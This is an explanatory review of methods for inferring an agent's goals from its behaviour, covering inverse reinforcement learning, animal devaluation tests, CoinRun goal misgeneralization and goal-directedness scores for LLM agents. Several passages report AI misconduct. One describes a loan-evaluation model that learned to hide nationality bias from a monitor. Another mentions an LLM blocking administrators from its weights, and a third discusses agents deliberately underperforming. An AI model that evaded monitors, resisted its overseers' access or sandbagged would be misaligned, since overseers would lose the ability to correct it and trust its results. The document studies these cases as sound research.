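Suppose a lamp lights up above the rewarded door, and a one-line program always goes to the lamp. The program picks the right door every time and scores 1 bit, nearly twice as much as the agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The score also adds up over many choices, so a thermostat that correctly switches the heating on or off every ten minutes makes 144 choices a day and could score up to 144 bits.

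This happens because the measure compares a goal with random guessing instead of with the best simple explanation, as Dennett's rule of parsimony requires. We can predict the one-line program perfectly by saying that it goes to the lamp. Adding that it wants the reward doesn't improve that prediction, even though attributing the goal gains 1 bit over chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others that comes closer to Dennett's rule, since it estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device".

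Some people will accept that a thermostat is highly goal-directed but add that its goal is very simple. That position is consistent, but it means a high score shows only that the outcome was probably no accident, not that the system has anything like a person's desires.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. Scoring an LLM on the text it produces tells us very little, because any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets a perfect score if we allow the goal of producing exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend looking at effects on the world, such as whether a patient gets an appointment. If we leave out the outcome that a system is really pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. The method also requires us to try out different ways of behaving in the system's environment, which is much harder in a hospital than in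 a grid of 40 squares.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that these choices prevent goal-directedness from being an objective measure. In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so we can't distinguish searching for cheese from wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as having influenced the outcome then depends on how we set up the model.

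The first example is less damaging than it looks. The mouse in the empty maze scores zero, but MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent. We can test whether the mouse wants cheese by putting some in the maze. Their critics' example of two mice is harder to answer. If both mice want the cheese and react to each other, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may just have a poor sense of smell. To work out what it should do, we have to model its beliefs about the other mouse's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. The same problem arises with agents that deal with people and other agents.

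Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely we should describe a goal. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Dennett's rule partly answers this by having us attribute the simpler goal unless the more precise one improves our predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a particular model fits a system. That seems right, but once we have chosen the model, we don't decide how well it fits. One hospital might ask whether its agent gets appointments booked and another whether it gets patients to have the test. They could get different scores for the same agent, and both could be correct.

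## Why the same behaviour fits several goals

More than one goal can predict the same behaviour well. The woman's brother recommends ibuprofen, although she takes warfarin, because he wants her to be well and believes the tablets are safe. Someone who wanted to hurt her and knew about the risk of bleeding would give her the same advice. We need to know either what an adviser wants or what he believes before we can work out the other.

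Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of the three, we can usually make a reasonable guess at the third. But we normally observe only the action, so we have to find out the beliefs or the desires some other way.

Opposite desires can lead sensible people to the same action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have unless he is holding the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the better cards win the money. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting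 him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. We could find out which by watching what she does when she knows his cards.

### Why an LLM's desires are hard to guess

We can usually guess what an animal wants. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, the "four Fs", are reasonable guesses in most situations. When a dog creeps towards a plate of food, we assume that it wants the food and infer that it believes nobody is watching.

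Nobody has a similar list for LLMs. Training reduces the error in an LLM's output, so one might suggest that the LLM wants to reduce its error. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which is partly true but doesn't describe what a fox is thinking about when it chases a rabbit.

An LLM's beliefs are also hard to identify, because they depend on context much more than an animal's do. If an experimenter tells an LLM that it is working for a bank, it may believe this, or it may treat the description as a role to play. Its goals and beliefs are therefore both uncertain. And since a chatbot only produces text, we can't easily compare what it says with what it does. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the pond, we can tell that he doesn't believe what he said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have no other behaviour to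 show us which statement it believes. Agents that use tools give us more behaviour to compare with their statements.

We can still explain LLMs' behaviour in everyday cases. Smith and colleagues themselves find it useful to say that a coding assistant is confused because it thinks a project uses a different tool. We can do this because we assume that the assistant wants to help with the project. The uncertainty matters when we doubt that assumption, which is also when someone is likely to ask about motives.

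Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to evaluate loan applications. The model summarised each application, and another copy of it made the decision from the summary. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say that telling which it was would take further investigation.

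### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists study a mathematical version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward, a number that rates each outcome, and the system learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the reverse problem of working out the reward from the actions. It is useful for self-driving cars, for example, because good drivers often can't describe exactly what they are aiming for.

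Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain what an observer can learn if the agent always acts optimally. In every situation, the agent's action must bring at least as much reward in the long run as any alternative would. Each alternative therefore gives the observer an inequality:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each situation the agent can be in. P_π gives the chances of moving from one situation to another if the agent behaves as observed, and P_a gives the chances if it takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any R that satisfies the inequality for every action could be the agent's reward.

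Many rewards always fit the same behaviour, but some of the differences between them don't matter. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which are the same values shifted and rescaled. A reward of zero for everything also satisfies every inequality, because all actions are equally good for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, and no experiment can rule this out.

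Goals that differ in ways that matter can also produce the same behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and go through y whenever that doesn't make the path longer. In some mazes, both goals produce exactly the same movements.

### The tea-drinker who may love coffee

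Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. We observe only the actions the two produce together.

Suppose a customer in a café always orders tea, although coffee is also available. Armstrong and Mindermann's three basic types of explanation would go like this:

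| Customer | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the customer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher value |
| Perfectly irrational coffee-lover | 0 | 1 | Takes the drink with the lower value |
| Indifferent device | 0 | 0 | Outputs "tea" whatever the values are |

All three order tea every time, so watching for longer doesn't help. If the customer buys tea on a day when it costs a pound more than coffee, that still fits a coffee-lover who irrationally picks the worst option. If the customer is also careful to collect the change, that fits too, as long as we add that the coffee-lover dislikes having money.

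Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't rule out any reward, even if they know what the agent would do in every possible situation. For any reward, there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

The natural reply is that the tea-lover is the simplest explanation. Their main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue roughly as follows:

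1. An explanation has to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three explanations. To get the rational one, for example, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.
3. So all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.
4. We can turn any explanation into one with the opposite goal by putting a minus sign on the reward and another on the planner, which adds almost no complexity.

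The second step shows that even the rational explanation may explain very little, since the only goal it attributes to an agent can be doing exactly what the agent does. A believable explanation of a real person is probably longer, because it has to include the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include many such details, so a rule that favours the shortest program would tend to choose the wrong explanation.

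Armstrong and Mindermann say this last part of their argument is mostly qualitative. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the correct explanation was the shortest. These qualifications don't much affect the trick with the two minus signs, since it works in any ordinary language.

The same trick affects the measure that scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. If tea is worth +1, coffee is worth −1 and the customer's competence β is 1.1, the predicted chance of ordering tea is 90%. If we swap the values and set β to −1.1, the prediction is the same, but now the customer prefers coffee and usually orders tea anyway. We can exclude this second reading by requiring β to be positive, but only by assuming that the customer doesn't systematically act against their own goal.

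In practice, nobody thinks a regular tea-drinker secretly prefers coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that we can't have got them from observation alone. For animals, we can defend the assumption that behaviour roughly serves desires, since an animal that reliably acted against its needs would soon die. Similarly, training an LLM strengthens whatever earned a reward, so it would be very odd if the result wanted the opposite of everything it had learned to do.

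That makes the irrational coffee-lover unlikely, but not the indifferent device, which produces suitable text without preferring any outcome. Many sceptics think an LLM is such a device. More ordinary combinations of goals and mistakes also remain possible. A health service may reassure patients too much because it wants them to like it, or because it wants them to be well and wrongly believes they need reassurance.

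A wrong guess can do harm if someone acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. But the purchases also fit the explanation that the advertisements made people act against their preferences.

### What an observer can learn by choosing the experiments

If we assume that an agent is rational, we can learn much more by changing its surroundings. In the maze with two squares, Amin and Singh move the walls so that the shortest path to x no longer passes through y. Suppose the agent now goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20%, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x.

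Amin and Singh then imagine an observer who can set up any environment at all. The procedure is easy to follow with drinks:

1. **Find the best and worst outcomes.** The observer makes the agent choose between pairs of drinks, keeps the winners, and repeats the process until one is left. A similar contest among the losers finds the worst. Suppose the best is tea and the worst is water.
2. **Offer a gamble.** The agent can have coffee for certain, or a gamble that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise.
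3. **Adjust the gamble.** If the agent takes the coffee, the observer raises p. If it takes the gamble, the observer lowers p. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.7, coffee is worth 0.7 on a scale from water at 0 to tea at 1.

Each round halves the remaining uncertainty. With 1,024 outcomes, the observer takes 10 rounds to find the best and 10 to find the worst. Another 7 rounds of gambles are enough to place all the others to within 1% of the scale. The total is this low only because a single round can include hundreds of choices.

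No real observer has this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points when it used observations from a single maze. Using several mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining possibilities as it could, worked better.

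These results assume that the agent acts optimally and has the same reward in every environment. An experimenter who applied the whole procedure to the irrational coffee-lover would mistake them for a consistent tea-lover. It is also doubtful that an LLM's reward stays the same across tests, because each test is a new context and may change the role the LLM is playing. An experimenter can learn more by moving the reward itself, but would still have to assume that the agent noticed.

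### When the system's picture of the world is unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that a system's behaviour can be hard to predict even when we know its goal. They assume that we can observe what the system is trying to maximise, that it always chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that it is right about the effects of its actions in the conditions where we have watched it, which they call grounding. Even under these assumptions, we don't know what the system believes about unfamiliar conditions.

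In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients, 40 have a particular blood pressure. Treatment A makes 20 of these 40 well, and B makes all 40 well. Each treatment also makes 20 of the other 60 patients well. The AI knows this, so it prefers B. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to that level.

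Nothing changes for the 40 patients who already had that level. But nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60 once their blood pressure has changed, so the AI's beliefs about them could be almost anything. Bellot and colleagues describe two pictures of the world that agree completely with the observations so far:

| Treatment | Patients well, usual conditions | With the second drug, first picture | With the second drug, second picture |
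|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 40 |

An AI with the first picture would choose B, and one with the second would switch to A. We can also work out the limits of the AI's preference. At worst, B helps only the original 40 patients while A helps 80, which puts B behind by 40. At best, B helps all 100 while A helps only 20, which puts B ahead by 80. Since B could be either behind or ahead, we can't rule out either choice.

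Observers can sometimes rule out a choice. If 95 of the 100 patients already had the new blood pressure level, and B did much better than A for them, the remaining five couldn't reverse the ranking. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible, and show that watching the system in more environments narrows the range of choices it might make. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, observers can't rule out any choice, however much data they have.

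The range widens if we are also unsure about the goal. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, and at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the hospital's measure are also healthy by the AI's. B could then be anywhere from 64 patients behind to 82 ahead by the AI's measure. If we assume no connection between the two measures, we can't infer from the observations which treatment the AI would prefer in the new conditions.

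Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't tell from behaviour whether an AI means to be fair. On their definition, an AI means to be fair to a patient if it believes she would have done equally well had she belonged to a different group. That belief is about something that didn't happen, and any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair. A hospital can still check whether its AI treats groups equally, which may be what the hospital most needs to know.

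### How precisely to describe a goal

Even if an agent is rational and we know its beliefs, we still have to decide how precisely to describe its goal, a question Rajcic and Søgaard raise. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They also mention an LLM that blocks administrators' access to its weights. The LLM might want to keep out everyone, or only people who intend to change it.

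A narrower goal can also fit an agent's behaviour better than the goal its designers intended and rewarded. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in a simulated grid from one square to four squares long, and the agent's score for pursuing it fell from 37.8 to 18.9. But when they had a program search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 for every size of goal. The agent always headed for the nearer squares, so a goal that covered only those squares explained its behaviour just as well. That goal also scored higher, because fewer ways of behaving would have achieved it.

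Beliefs are imprecise in the same way. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He may not believe specifically that it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and there may be no fact about which more precise belief he has. If so, some questions about exactly what a system wants may also have no answer.

A judge can ignore differences between goals that wouldn't affect anything the system might do. If the agent that books blood tests treats each patient properly, it probably doesn't matter whether it wants this patient tested or wants all such patients tested. But it does matter whether it wants the patient to have a test or only wants an appointment on record, because with the second goal it might book a time when she can't come.

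### Recovering motives that researchers had assigned

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule measured how much observers can learn from behaviour when the answers can be checked. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small LLM, play characters in a text-based dungeon. Its instructions gave each character one of four motives (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of the nine moral outlooks in Dungeons & Dragons, which range from lawful good to chaotic evil. Starace and Soule call these outlooks belief systems, but they are closer to values than to the beliefs in the triangle.

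The dungeon had 100 rooms, most of which contained a moral dilemma. Starace and Soule collected 10,338 games with about 1.2 million recorded steps. They trained classifiers on most of the games and tested them on the rest, then tested them without retraining on games played by three other LLMs.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy on new games by the same LLM | Accuracy on games by other LLMs |
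|---|---|---|---|
| Motive (4 options) | 25% | 98–100% | 59–64% |
| Moral outlook (9 options) | 11% | 34% | 11–22% |

The classifiers identified motives better than outlooks, even after accounting for how much easier it is to choose from four options than from nine. Identifying one of four equally likely motives takes log₂(4) = 2 bits of information, and identifying one of nine equally likely outlooks takes log₂(9) ≈ 3.17 bits. The classifiers recovered 1.95 bits about motives (97% of what was available) but only 0.52 bits about outlooks (16%).

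The list's contents matter more than its length. The four motives often call for different actions, and the objects were designed to separate them. For instance, a character who wants wealth should take a heavy golden idol, but a character in a hurry should leave it behind. Moral outlooks overlap much more. A character may help a stranger out of duty, compassion or because the rules require it, and the help looks the same.

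Starace and Soule also kept only games in which the character earned at least 70% of the available points for acting in character. This was a sensible way to get clean data, but it removed agents whose behaviour fitted their motives badly. The classifiers could also read the questions that characters asked, and a character who asks what a scepter is worth largely reveals its motive. The classifiers had to choose one of the four motives, so if a character collected treasure in order to give it away, the nearest available answer would still be wealth.

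The near-perfect score therefore shows that behaviour can be enough to choose between a few distinct motives when one of them is known to be correct. It doesn't show that observers could identify an agent's motive without such a list. Even with the list, the classifiers had partly learned how one LLM acts out each motive. On the other LLMs' games, they recognised at least 98% of the characters who wanted wealth, but no more than 21% of those who wanted safety. Since the characters were following instructions, we could also say that they all had the same motive, to play their parts well.

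The classifiers identified evil characters 43% of the time on average and good ones about 31% of the time. Starace and Soule suggest that this is because there are more reasons to help someone than to betray them. They admit that the LLM's safety training might also have made its evil characters easier to spot. If their explanation is right, people who monitor AI agents can infer less about an agent's values from good behaviour than from bad behaviour.

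### Preferences fitted to an LLM's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked LLMs to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for a set of values that would explain the choices, instead of assigning motives. This kind of model gives each outcome an average value with some random variation, so an LLM chooses more consistently when the averages are further apart. If the difference between two values has a standard deviation of 1, an LLM that picks tea over coffee 84% of the time values tea 1 unit more on average. Mazeika and colleagues reported that such values fitted the choices of larger LLMs better, and took this as evidence that value systems emerge as LLMs grow.

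A good fit is informative, because an LLM that answered at random or had circular preferences would not produce one. The main criticism is that an LLM's choices can shift with the wording of the question. If the LLM chose tea 84% of the time when asked which drink it preferred, but only 50% of the time when asked which it would order, the difference of 1 unit would disappear. Both sets of answers could be internally consistent, and we would have no obvious reason to treat either as what the LLM really wants.

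Researchers can average an LLM's answers over several wordings, but the average may hide the reason for those answers. Suppose an LLM always picks whichever drink the question mentions first. If we ask about tea and coffee in both orders, it will choose each half the time, and a model fitted to its answers will give the two drinks equal values. An LLM with no preference between the drinks would get the same result, even if the order had no effect on its choices.

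## Tests that tell goals apart and separate unwillingness from inability

An agent that wants a patient to have her blood test and one that only wants an appointment on record will make the same bookings as long as she can get to any appointment. To tell the goals apart, a judge can follow four steps:

1. **Name at least two rival goals.** Here they are a completed test and an appointment on record.
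2. **Find a situation in which they predict different actions.** Suppose the clinic offers a slot this Saturday and another ten days later, and the patient's son is getting married on Saturday. An agent that wants her to have the test should take the later slot. An agent that only wants an appointment on record has no reason to pass over the first slot it finds.
3. **Change one thing.** The judge adds the wedding to the patient's diary and leaves the clinic, the instructions and the order of the slots as they were.
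4. **Compare with a control.** An identical agent gets the same request from a patient whose diary is empty.

Without the control, a judge who saw the agent choose the later slot couldn't rule out that it always takes the last slot listed. The judge also needs repeated runs, because an LLM's output is partly random. If the agent took the later slot in 18 of 20 runs with the wedding and in 2 of 20 without it, the wedding almost certainly made the difference.

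If the agent booked Saturday in nearly every run, it may not be trying to get her tested, or it may never have opened the diary. The judge should therefore check separately that the agent can find the wedding when someone asks about it.

This procedure compares only the goals on the list. It doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't single out one goal from all those that fit.

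### Whether a rat wants the pellet

Animal psychologists have used tests of this kind for decades. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for judging whether an animal acts on a desire and a belief. The action should change when its outcome loses value (the desire criterion) and when it no longer produces that outcome (the belief criterion).

The usual test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then taught the rats to dislike the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less.

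In a devaluation test, pressing the lever normally produces no pellets. If it did, a rat could learn from the bad taste to avoid the lever. Without pellets, the rat can only combine what it remembers about the lever with its new dislike of the food.

The illness itself might also make a rat sluggish, so experimenters need a control. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues in which the control rats got the same pellets and the same illness, but on different days. Rats that had learned to connect the pellets with the illness pressed the lever less than the controls did during the signal for food, even after 66 training sessions. Another control uses two levers that produce different foods, because a rat that was merely tired would have no reason to favour one lever. In *A Closer Look at the Effects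 of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had eaten their fill of one food pressed less on the lever for that food than on the other.

Some rats fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had come to dislike their sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats that hadn't while no pellets arrived. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others, so they did dislike the food. Psychologists call an action like their earlier pressing a habit, meaning that a signal triggers it whatever its outcome is now worth.

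Experimenters test the belief criterion by breaking the link between action and outcome. In *Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making and blocks habitual responding*, animals could poke their noses into one of two holes. Food pellets depended on poking at the first hole, but arrived at the same rate whatever the animal did at the second. With both holes open, an animal guided by what its pokes achieve should prefer the first, whereas an animal acting from habit should use both about equally.

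*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives an example of behaviour that fails the belief criterion. A pigeon pecks at a small light because it has learned that the light signals food. The experimenter then arranges that food follows the light only if the pigeon doesn't peck. Pecking cancels the food, so the light stops signalling food and the pigeon gradually stops pecking. Food then follows the light again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. The cycle can continue indefinitely. Each success at holding back sets the pigeon pecking again, so it isn't failing to discover that holding back works.

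A thermostat also fails the belief criterion. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat in a cold room and cannot detect that its signal no longer has any effect.

An animal can have a goal and still fail a test for it. Heyes and Dickinson report that making a rat thirsty increases its efforts to get sugar water only if it has already tasted the sugar water while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rat had no goal. Similarly, according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry don't press less when well fed until they have eaten the pellets in that state and found that they want them less.

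### What a rat needs to understand to pass

A rat that passes both tests is controlled by a goal, but it may not understand why its action is a good one. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes actions that happen because they are reasonable from actions that happen because the agent sees them as reasonable. In his example, someone sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. She may be trying to reach the bus before it goes, or hoping that the driver will see her and wait. More likely, she feels only dismay at missing the bus and isn't thinking about why she should run, but she is still running for a purpose.

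Butterfill thinks rats, dogs and infants act purposefully without knowing that they have reasons. They care about the outcome and fit their actions to it. If he is right, a devaluation test can show that a rat presses the lever to get a pellet, but not that it grasps this as a reason for pressing.

Someone who thinks competence is enough for understanding can reply that the rat understands that pressing produces pellets, since it uses this fact in new circumstances. This fairly describes what the test measures, but it credits the rat with understanding only one cause and one effect, which is far less than understanding pellets. A machine that plans ahead can also pass the test easily. A navigation app chooses another route when it receives data that a road is closed, but few people would say that it understands roads.

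Haugeland would object for a different reason. He holds that understanding requires caring, and the rat's passing the test fits that view, since the rat has to eat and a pellet matters to it. But the navigation app gets the same result with nothing at stake, so a judge can't use devaluation to determine whether a goal matters to the system that has it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Heyes and Dickinson advise testing animals outside their natural conditions. Evolution has fitted even unthinking behaviour to those conditions, so it will look rational there. Training similarly fits a machine's behaviour to the conditions it was trained in, and the best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

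Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. To an observer, the trained agent would have seemed to want the coin.

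But the goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" would have produced the same movements throughout training. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random places the agent could reach. The agent often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level, although this earned no reward. It still handled the enemies and obstacles well, so its low score wasn't due to a lack of skill.

Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't reliably pursuing it, but doesn't fully reveal what the agent was pursuing. It may have been heading for the end of the level, for the wall, or just to the right. An experimenter would need levels that end on the left or have the wall somewhere else to tell these goals apart.

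Langosco and colleagues reduced the coincidence by placing the coin at random in more of the training levels, and the agent went for the coin more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin even though it had earned rewards only in levels with the coin at the end. It also practised in levels with the coin elsewhere, but received no information about rewards there.

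These agents were small networks trained on one game, so the results are weak evidence of how often LLMs acquire the wrong goal. But they show that an agent in new conditions can competently pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

### Devaluing an outcome for an LLM agent

To devalue the booking agent's outcome, a judge could add a note to the patient's record saying that her doctor has replaced warfarin with a drug that doesn't require regular blood tests. An agent that wants her properly cared for should stop booking the tests, while one that wants appointments on record should keep booking them. To test the belief criterion, the judge could have the clinic's online form keep displaying confirmations without creating appointments. An agent that checks the clinic's calendar and then phones the clinic is tracking what its action achieves.

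The note should state only the fact about the drug. If it also told the agent to stop booking tests, stopping would show only that the agent follows instructions. This problem doesn't arise with rats, because experimenters can't tell a rat that sucrose is now worthless.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for LLM agents, though they haven't run it. They would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one for much longer, to give certain responses to certain cues. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. The final test would give no feedback, for the same reason that the lever in a devaluation test gives no pellets.

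If both copies stopped responding for the worthless outcome, their responses would be goal-directed. If only the copy with long training carried on, that would look like a habit. If both carried on and couldn't identify which response earned which outcome, the more likely explanation would be that they didn't know what their actions do. Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour alone won't settle this, because there are many ways to solve a simple task. An LLM's training text also describes habits, so it might reproduce the pattern psychologists describe.

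Some earlier evidence suggests that LLMs can use knowledge of outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber cite a text-based choice task in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning from a model of which actions lead to which results. A devaluation test would show whether an agent uses this ability after training.

Experimenters also have to keep an agent's explanations from influencing its score. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026), a model has to give one of six responses: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the output as invalid. Before the model answers, the experimenters fix the expected response according to what they have changed, and they don't reveal it in the prompt. This prevents the model from gaining credit with a persuasive explanation, and the experimenters from deciding afterwards that they expected whatever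 it did.

The list of rival goals may also need to include mixtures. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (*Technical Report*, 2025) put LLM agents in charge of simulated share portfolios, with goals such as maximising profits or minimising emissions. In some runs, the assigned goal changed partway through. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. Agents whose stated goal had drifted nearly always named a hybrid, such as balancing profits and emissions, when the switch was the only pressure on them. Only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal itself. A test that allowed only the two original goals would have misdescribed most of these answers, although what an agent says about its goal is weaker evidence than which shares it buys.

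### Telling "would not" from "could not"

An agent that fails a test may lack the goal or the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents in a simulated grid, where consistent failure may just reflect limited ability. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a score that doesn't separate the two, since a clumsy agent scores low however hard it tries.

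Clinical neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be exaggerating a memory loss. One method is a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. On 20 questions, the chance of guessing three or fewer correctly is about 1 in 780, so such a score suggests that the patient knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Schulz and Scheuber describe this test as one of the standards they adapt for machines. An LLM that scored that badly would almost certainly have information about the answers, but it might have mixed up the labels A and B rather than hidden what it knew.

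Most unwillingness is less extreme, and shows up as doing worse than one could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure it by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is:

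GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

R is the total reward on the task, and E means the average over many attempts. π is how the agent actually behaves, π₀ is choosing actions at random, and π* ranges over every way of behaving that the agent's measured abilities permit. The score is the agent's improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement it was capable of. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, one that performs at chance scores 0, and one that does worse than chance scores below 0. A score above 1 would mean the evaluators had misjudged the agent's abilities.

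Suppose three agents each book tests for 100 patients, and a booking counts only if the patient can attend. These figures are invented:

| Agent | Expected by chance | Possible with its abilities | Achieved | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 50 | (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 50 | (50 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 1 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 5 | (5 − 20) / (80 − 20) = −0.25 |

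A hospital that looked only at results would rate agents A and B equally, even though B is doing its best and needs better skills, while A has the skills but achieves only half the improvement they make possible. C does so badly that it must be using the patients' diaries somehow, perhaps by reading busy days as free ones.

### Blocks and measurements

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All have since been overtaken. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement and 0.4 cm after averaging four. There were four tasks:

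- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which means finding out which blocks are tallest.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** Work out the two equal towers and build them, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
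- **Combined.** Build two equal towers without knowing the heights in advance.

To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues also gave it the parts of each task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had alone. For the tallest tower, for example, they added the model's errors from the separate height estimates to the blocks' true heights and picked the two blocks with the highest totals. They took the average true height of that pair, over 10,000 simulations, as the performance the model was capable of.

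Most models fell short of what they were capable of, especially when they had to gather information. They all took fewer measurements per block when they needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built the tower without doing so, and the tower was poor.

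Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Neither solved the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but both did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building towers when that was all they had to do, yet did no better than other models on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. These similar rankings suggest that goal-directedness is fairly stable in each model, at least for stacking blocks.

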